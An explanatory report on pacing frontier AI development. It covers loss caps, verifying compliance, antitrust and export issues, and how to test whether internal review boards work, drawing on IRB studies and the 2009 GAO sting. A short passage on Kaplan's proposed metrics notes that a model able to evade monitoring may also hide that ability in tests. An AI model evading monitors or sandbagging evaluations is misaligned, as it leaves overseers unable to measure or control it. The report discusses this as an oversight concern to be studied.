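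*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for the measure. It argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is the key to progress in AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's figures and lists three drawbacks. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, so it misses any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows his examples as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

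| OpenAI model | Loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. The third is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

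In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would still slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and labs facing a cap would have a strong reason to find other ways to make progress, so the slowdown is probable but perhaps temporary.

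Kaplan wants labs to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more relevant to a reviewer than loss is, but harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability in a test.

### Checking that rivals comply

A shared limit needs a measure that means the same thing in every lab, which published loss figures don't yet provide. Each company calculates loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

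An outside tester could solve part of this by running every lab's model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. Each lab would first have to commit to an exact model file, for example by submitting its hash, because otherwise it could hand over a weaker version. The tester would also need to replace the text regularly in case it leaked into someone's training data. These steps wouldn't detect a lab that had deliberately made its model's loss look worse, so the tester would also need capability tests.

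A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on a model's abilities. Computer logs can show when a company first used a model for research, and an embedded evaluator can notice if staff use it early. Secret training runs are harder to detect, although large ones need a lot of electricity and many chips, which are hard to hide. This evidence will become weaker if labs learn to train capable models with less computing power.

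### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If two labs agreed to launch nothing for six months, they would not have to race each other, but customers would lose six months of competition.

Regulators have acted against companies that agreed to slow a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for jointly delaying pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

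AI labs might not be able to defend an agreement on the grounds that it would make products safer, even though this is a real difference from the carmakers' agreements, which made the air dirtier. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that an industry can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

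Some forms of cooperation carry much less risk than others:

- Labs can share test methods and warnings about hazards. They should keep prices, customers and launch dates out of the conversation.
- Each lab can announce its own limit and keep to it whatever others do. Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, has labs individually adopting "common limits," although a court can infer a secret agreement from meetings and matching conduct.
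- Labs can ask the Justice Department how it would view a plan before they start.
- They can jointly ask the government for a law. US courts generally protect this even when the law would reduce competition.

Before a review body contacts a rival about a dangerous result, a lawyer should approve the subject of the conversation. The lawyer shouldn't cite antitrust law to block every call, because warning a rival that a safeguard has failed is very different from agreeing with it on when to launch.

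### Rivals abroad

A US law can't bind a lab in China, so many people argue that regulation would only give China the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centers, stronger security against theft, and action against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs.

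Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, which it supports, because it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Still, a lead for American labs gives a regulator time. A 60-day wait would use a third of a six-month lead, but all of a six-week one.

The race model suggests that even a one-sided rule can help. Suppose a law makes one of two labs take full precautions and leaves the other free. The free lab's best safety level is about 0.82. The free lab wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% if neither lab is bound. Because its rival is slower, the free lab has less need to cut corners and becomes more careful.

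Surprisingly, the regulated lab also does better, with an expected payoff of 0.33 compared with 0.25 in the unregulated race. It couldn't get this result just by promising to follow the rule, because once its rival had become more careful, it would gain by secretly cutting its own precautions. Someone else has to enforce the rule. These figures assume that a rival's victory is no worse than a disaster, which a government that feared foreign domination more than an accident might not accept.

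### Whether rules favor large companies

Rules can protect the companies that already lead an industry. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The larger company also has more lawyers and more contacts in government, and may have helped to write the rule.

The state laws reduce this problem by placing their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a frontier model and escape most of the rules. In California it would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents.

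Proposed limits differ in whom they help. A cap on capability would let smaller labs catch up while the leaders were held at the cap. An equal waiting period for every lab would keep them in the same order. A license to train could favor incumbents most, especially if applications were slow and expensive. A requirement to monitor users after release could rule out models that people download and run themselves.

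An agency could publish its tests, charge fees in proportion to revenue and set a deadline for its own decisions. Late cases could go to a more senior official instead of passing automatically. The agency would also need its own specialists. Cohen told Newsweek that there must be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies." Without it, regulators would have to rely on the largest labs to explain which models were dangerous.

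## Testing whether the review works

A review body can follow every rule in its charter and still miss dangerous projects. The number of projects reviewers approve and whether a disaster has followed are poor measures of their work, though a company will be tempted to use them.

### Approvals and quiet years

Coast IRB, a commercial review board in Colorado, approved all 356 studies it received over five years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether every study was sound, Coast made researchers fix the flaws first, or nobody read the studies carefully. Rejections don't prove that a review works either, because a board that rejects one project in five may be rejecting the wrong ones.

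Serious harms are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the review works. Suppose a careless review body lets through a serious incident once every 10 years on average, and a careful one once every 20 years. The chance of three years without an incident is 74% for the careless body and 86% for the careful one. If a company initially thinks its reviewers are equally likely to be careless or careful, three such years should raise its confidence that they are careful from 50% to only 54%.

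When reviewers remove a dataset from a training run, nobody sees what harm, if any, the model would have caused had it been trained on that data. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, noted that it is hard to measure how much harm institutional review boards prevent without something like a randomized trial. In an AI company, such a trial would mean randomly exempting some hazardous projects from review.

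### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University asked researchers whether its Ethics and Society Review had changed their work. The review covers risks to society that IRBs leave out, including dual use. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year.

The review has leverage over applicants because a major AI funding program at Stanford releases grants only after they complete it. Applicants write a statement about the risks of their project and how they will reduce them. At least two faculty members read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and asks some applicants to respond to its comments. It can recommend against funding, but the program makes the final decision.

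The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Its approval rate was therefore the same as Coast's, but its members had raised new risks in 26 of the 35 small projects.

One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific protections. The team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel accepted the team's promise to explain the privacy features in all its papers. This promise counts as influence by the panel, though it might not stop any employer from using the sensor for surveillance.

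Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, compared with 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a response. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again.

These results are encouraging, but they rely on researchers' own accounts. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't reply, the true share of projects influenced would be about 38%. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four interviewees could name a concrete change they had made. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. One said the panel's advice came too late because the team had already collected its data.

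Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what researchers thought or did before the review, and a few researchers had applied to the program because it included a review. They also did not test whether different panelists would have given the same advice.

A company can get better evidence by saving each project's plan before and after review. Someone outside the team can then count the changes that reduce a hazard, such as deleting data or removing a model's internet access, separately from changes in wording.

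### Consistency and safety in IRBs

IRBs have existed for decades, but there is little research on how well they work. A 2011 systematic review found only 43 empirical studies of academic IRBs in the United States, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*.

Researchers know most about how inconsistently committees decide. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* counted 61 studies of differences between ethics committees, and several studies found that IRBs applied the same guidelines differently. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that decisions vary widely even on a well-defined topic such as harm to human subjects. Dual-use reviewers will probably disagree more, since they have to predict how strangers will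 use the research.

A company should know how much its decisions depend on who reviews a project, and it can find out by giving the same files to two groups. The groups can disagree without either being wrong. SACHRP notes that reasonable boards may give different weight to the same ethical principles.

Simple agreement rates can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. If two groups each approved 90% of projects at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The company should look mainly at the projects that at least one group wanted to change or stop, and ask why the groups disagreed when they did.

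There is even less evidence about safety. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews, but half of the reviews didn't compare risks with benefits. Of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% didn't address ways to reduce that risk. A board can therefore ask for changes to nearly every project and still neglect the main risk.

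*Institutional Review Boards*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, explains that nobody has settled whether review works because there is no validated measure of how well IRBs protect people. Nine of the 11 IRBs in its sample collected performance data, but most of it covered the number and speed of reviews, customer satisfaction or compliance with regulations.

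Inspections have a similar weakness, because a board can keep good records and still make bad decisions. Among IRBs that the FDA warned or restricted after inspections between 2010 and 2021, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Another federal office, which inspected fewer than 1% of its IRBs each year, said it had found no major systemic problems in recent routine inspections. GAO couldn't tell whether the office had found none because it inspected so few IRBs.

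The agencies have since consulted experts on how to measure effectiveness, but as of GAO's last update in December 2025, they had not adopted a new method. One option GAO suggested was to give IRBs mock studies and see whether they notice the problems, as its own investigators had already done in secret.

### The fake study of 2009

In 2008 and early 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a product to help women heal after surgery. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how they forged the researcher's résumé and medical license and used a mailbox as the company's address. The plan was to pour a liter of the product into each patient's abdomen. They based the product on a real one that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental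 Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a March 2009 hearing.

The investigators sent the study to three commercial IRBs, which they chose partly because these asked for less paperwork than others.

| Board | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | Simpler language in the consent form | Approved the study 7–0, describing the product as "probably very safe" |
| Second board | Results of the animal tests that the application mentioned | Did not approve it; an employee later called it "awful" and "junk" |
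| Third board | A diagram of the surgeon's incisions, and details of when and where the tests would happen | Rejected it unanimously, according to a member who called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the product for sale. One of Coast's doctors questioned this but told colleagues that the answer wouldn't change the recommendation, and nobody searched the FDA's public database. The chair voted for the study without reading it in full. Coast usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study and advertised its speed.

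Even the two careful boards didn't question the forged résumé or license. They stopped the study by asking for evidence that the investigators couldn't easily fake.

GAO also invented an IRB, with a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the fake board to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. According to the hearing record, a research coordinator said the company had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. The health department registered the fake board and approved the fake device company's application for the status that researchers need before they can receive federal funds. The three employees who handled about 600 registrations and applications a month didn't check whether the information was true.

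Coast discovered the deception five months after approving the study, when the House committee asked for its documents. Once Coast's staff looked into the company behind the study, they uncovered the deception in only four or five hours. At the hearing, Coast's chief executive called the test an "elaborate scheme" that had harmed the business (Medical Device Daily, 2009). Days later, Coast promised twelve reforms (Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms*, 2009).

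In April the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new subjects join existing ones (FDA, *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*, 2009). The restrictions affected about 300 trials and more than 3,000 researchers. Before the end of the month, Coast announced that it would close and transfer its trials to other boards (Koustas, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, 2009; CenterWatch, *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*).

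The fake study revealed more about Coast than 356 approvals had, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance.

### Running a covert test inside a company

An AI company could test its own reviewers in much the same way:

1. The board's safety committee approves the test. One director and an outside specialist write a fake proposal. Reviewers know that such tests happen, but not when.
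2. The authors base the proposal on a real past hazard and plant several flaws. One should be a false statement that takes minutes to check, such as a claim that an earlier review cleared the dataset. They leave out any detail that would help an attacker.
3. A real team leader submits it in the usual way.
4. The project has no model, data or computing budget, so an approval can't set anything in motion. The director reveals the test as soon as the reviewers decide.
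5. The specialist records which flaws the reviewers found, which documents they requested and whether they checked the false statement. The results go to the safety committee and don't affect anyone's pay.

The company can also use these tests to measure the effect of a deadline. It could give half of the proposals a launch date two weeks away and the rest no date. If reviewers find 80% of the planted flaws without a date and 50% with one, the safety committee has evidence that deadlines weaken the review, without relying on managers to admit to schedule pressure.

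A few tests are not enough to show whether the review works. Reviewers who miss a serious flaw 30% of the time still have a 24% chance of passing four tests in a row, but only a 3% chance of passing ten. If a full review takes 40 hours, as in the earlier example, four tests a year would take 160 hours of staff time. A large company could spare that time for the two or three years needed to run ten tests, though a startup probably couldn't.

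The tests cover only flaws that their designers thought of. They also can't show whether real teams describe their projects honestly, so the company needs to audit real cases too.

### Auditing projects cleared as harmless

Suppose a company's screeners clear 200 projects as harmless in a year and are wrong about four. An auditor selects projects at random, giving each a one in four chance of being audited, matching the upper limit for federal audits of negative attestations.

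The audit has a 75% chance of leaving out any particular project. The chance that it leaves out all four mistakes is 0.75^4, or 32%, so it has about a 68% chance of including at least one. This equals the chance of finding a mistake only if auditors recognize every mistake in the files they read. The table also shows the results if they recognize only half.

| Share of projects audited | Chance of finding a mistake if auditors recognize every error | If they recognize half |
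|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 19% |
| 25% | 68% | 41% |
| 50% | 94% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 94% |

Using better auditors can help as much as auditing more projects. Auditors should come from outside the screening team and judge each project before they see the original decision, since they may otherwise just agree with it. They should also look at what the researchers actually did, because the original form may have left out the hazard.

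A clean audit is only moderately reassuring. Even if the screeners had misjudged ten projects, an audit of a quarter of the projects would miss all ten about 6% of the time. If the audit finds a mistake, the company should do more than correct that one project, because one error in 50 projects suggests about three more among the 150 that nobody checked.

The auditor is more likely to find a mistake by checking more of the decisions that screeners made under pressure. Suppose they cleared 40 of the 200 projects in the week before a launch. The auditor could check 20 of those and about 30 of the other 160, still about 50 files in total. If all four mistakes came from the rushed week, the chance of including at least one would rise from 68% to 94%. If mistakes were equally likely in every project, the chance would stay at about 68%.

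### Warning signs and how people can hide them

Audits and covert tests are occasional, so the safety committee also needs figures that it can check every few months.

| Measure | Warning sign | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed, compared with the time reviewers requested | Reviewers ask for 20 days and repeatedly get 12 | Managers persuade reviewers to ask for less, or reviewers ask for more than they need |
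| Share of projects that review changes | It falls toward zero, or drops before launches | Reviewers request trivial edits, or teams include an obvious flaw so that they can remove it |
| Decisions overruled | Overrulings increase, or most of them favor one product | Managers press reviewers before the decision, so there is nothing to overrule |
| Late submissions | More teams submit their documents too close to a launch | Teams submit incomplete documents on time |
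| Reviewer turnover | Several reviewers leave within a year, especially after objecting | The company keeps a critic on the list but stops assigning them cases |
| Incidents in work that nobody referred for review | Any serious incident, or a growing number of small ones | Staff record incidents as minor faults or don't report them |

None of these signs proves that the review has failed. A reviewer may leave for a better job, and a drop in changes may mean that teams have learned to write safer plans. With only about 22 full reviews a year, two or three unusual cases can shift a percentage substantially. The committee should use the figures to decide which files to read and whom to interview.

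The company should avoid turning its measures of the review into targets. SACHRP warns that measuring IRBs could, like performance targets in schools, lead to "teaching to the standard" at the expense of other work. If the company rewards reviewers for changing 60% of projects, they will find something to change in that many.

Wherever possible, the figures should come from the company's own systems. GAO found 96 organizations that had reported the same number of studies for every IRB they ran. Officials at one admitted that they had added up the work of eight boards and reported the total for each. Inspectors used these numbers to help decide which boards to visit. A company's release system can record when a team submitted its documents and when the model launched, so nobody has to ask the team.

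Incidents in projects that were never sent for review need the closest attention because the reviewers had no chance to catch the hazards. After each one, someone outside the team should fill in the short form using only what the team could have known before the project began. If those answers would have triggered a review, the company should find out why the team didn't send the project in. If not, the form needs another question.
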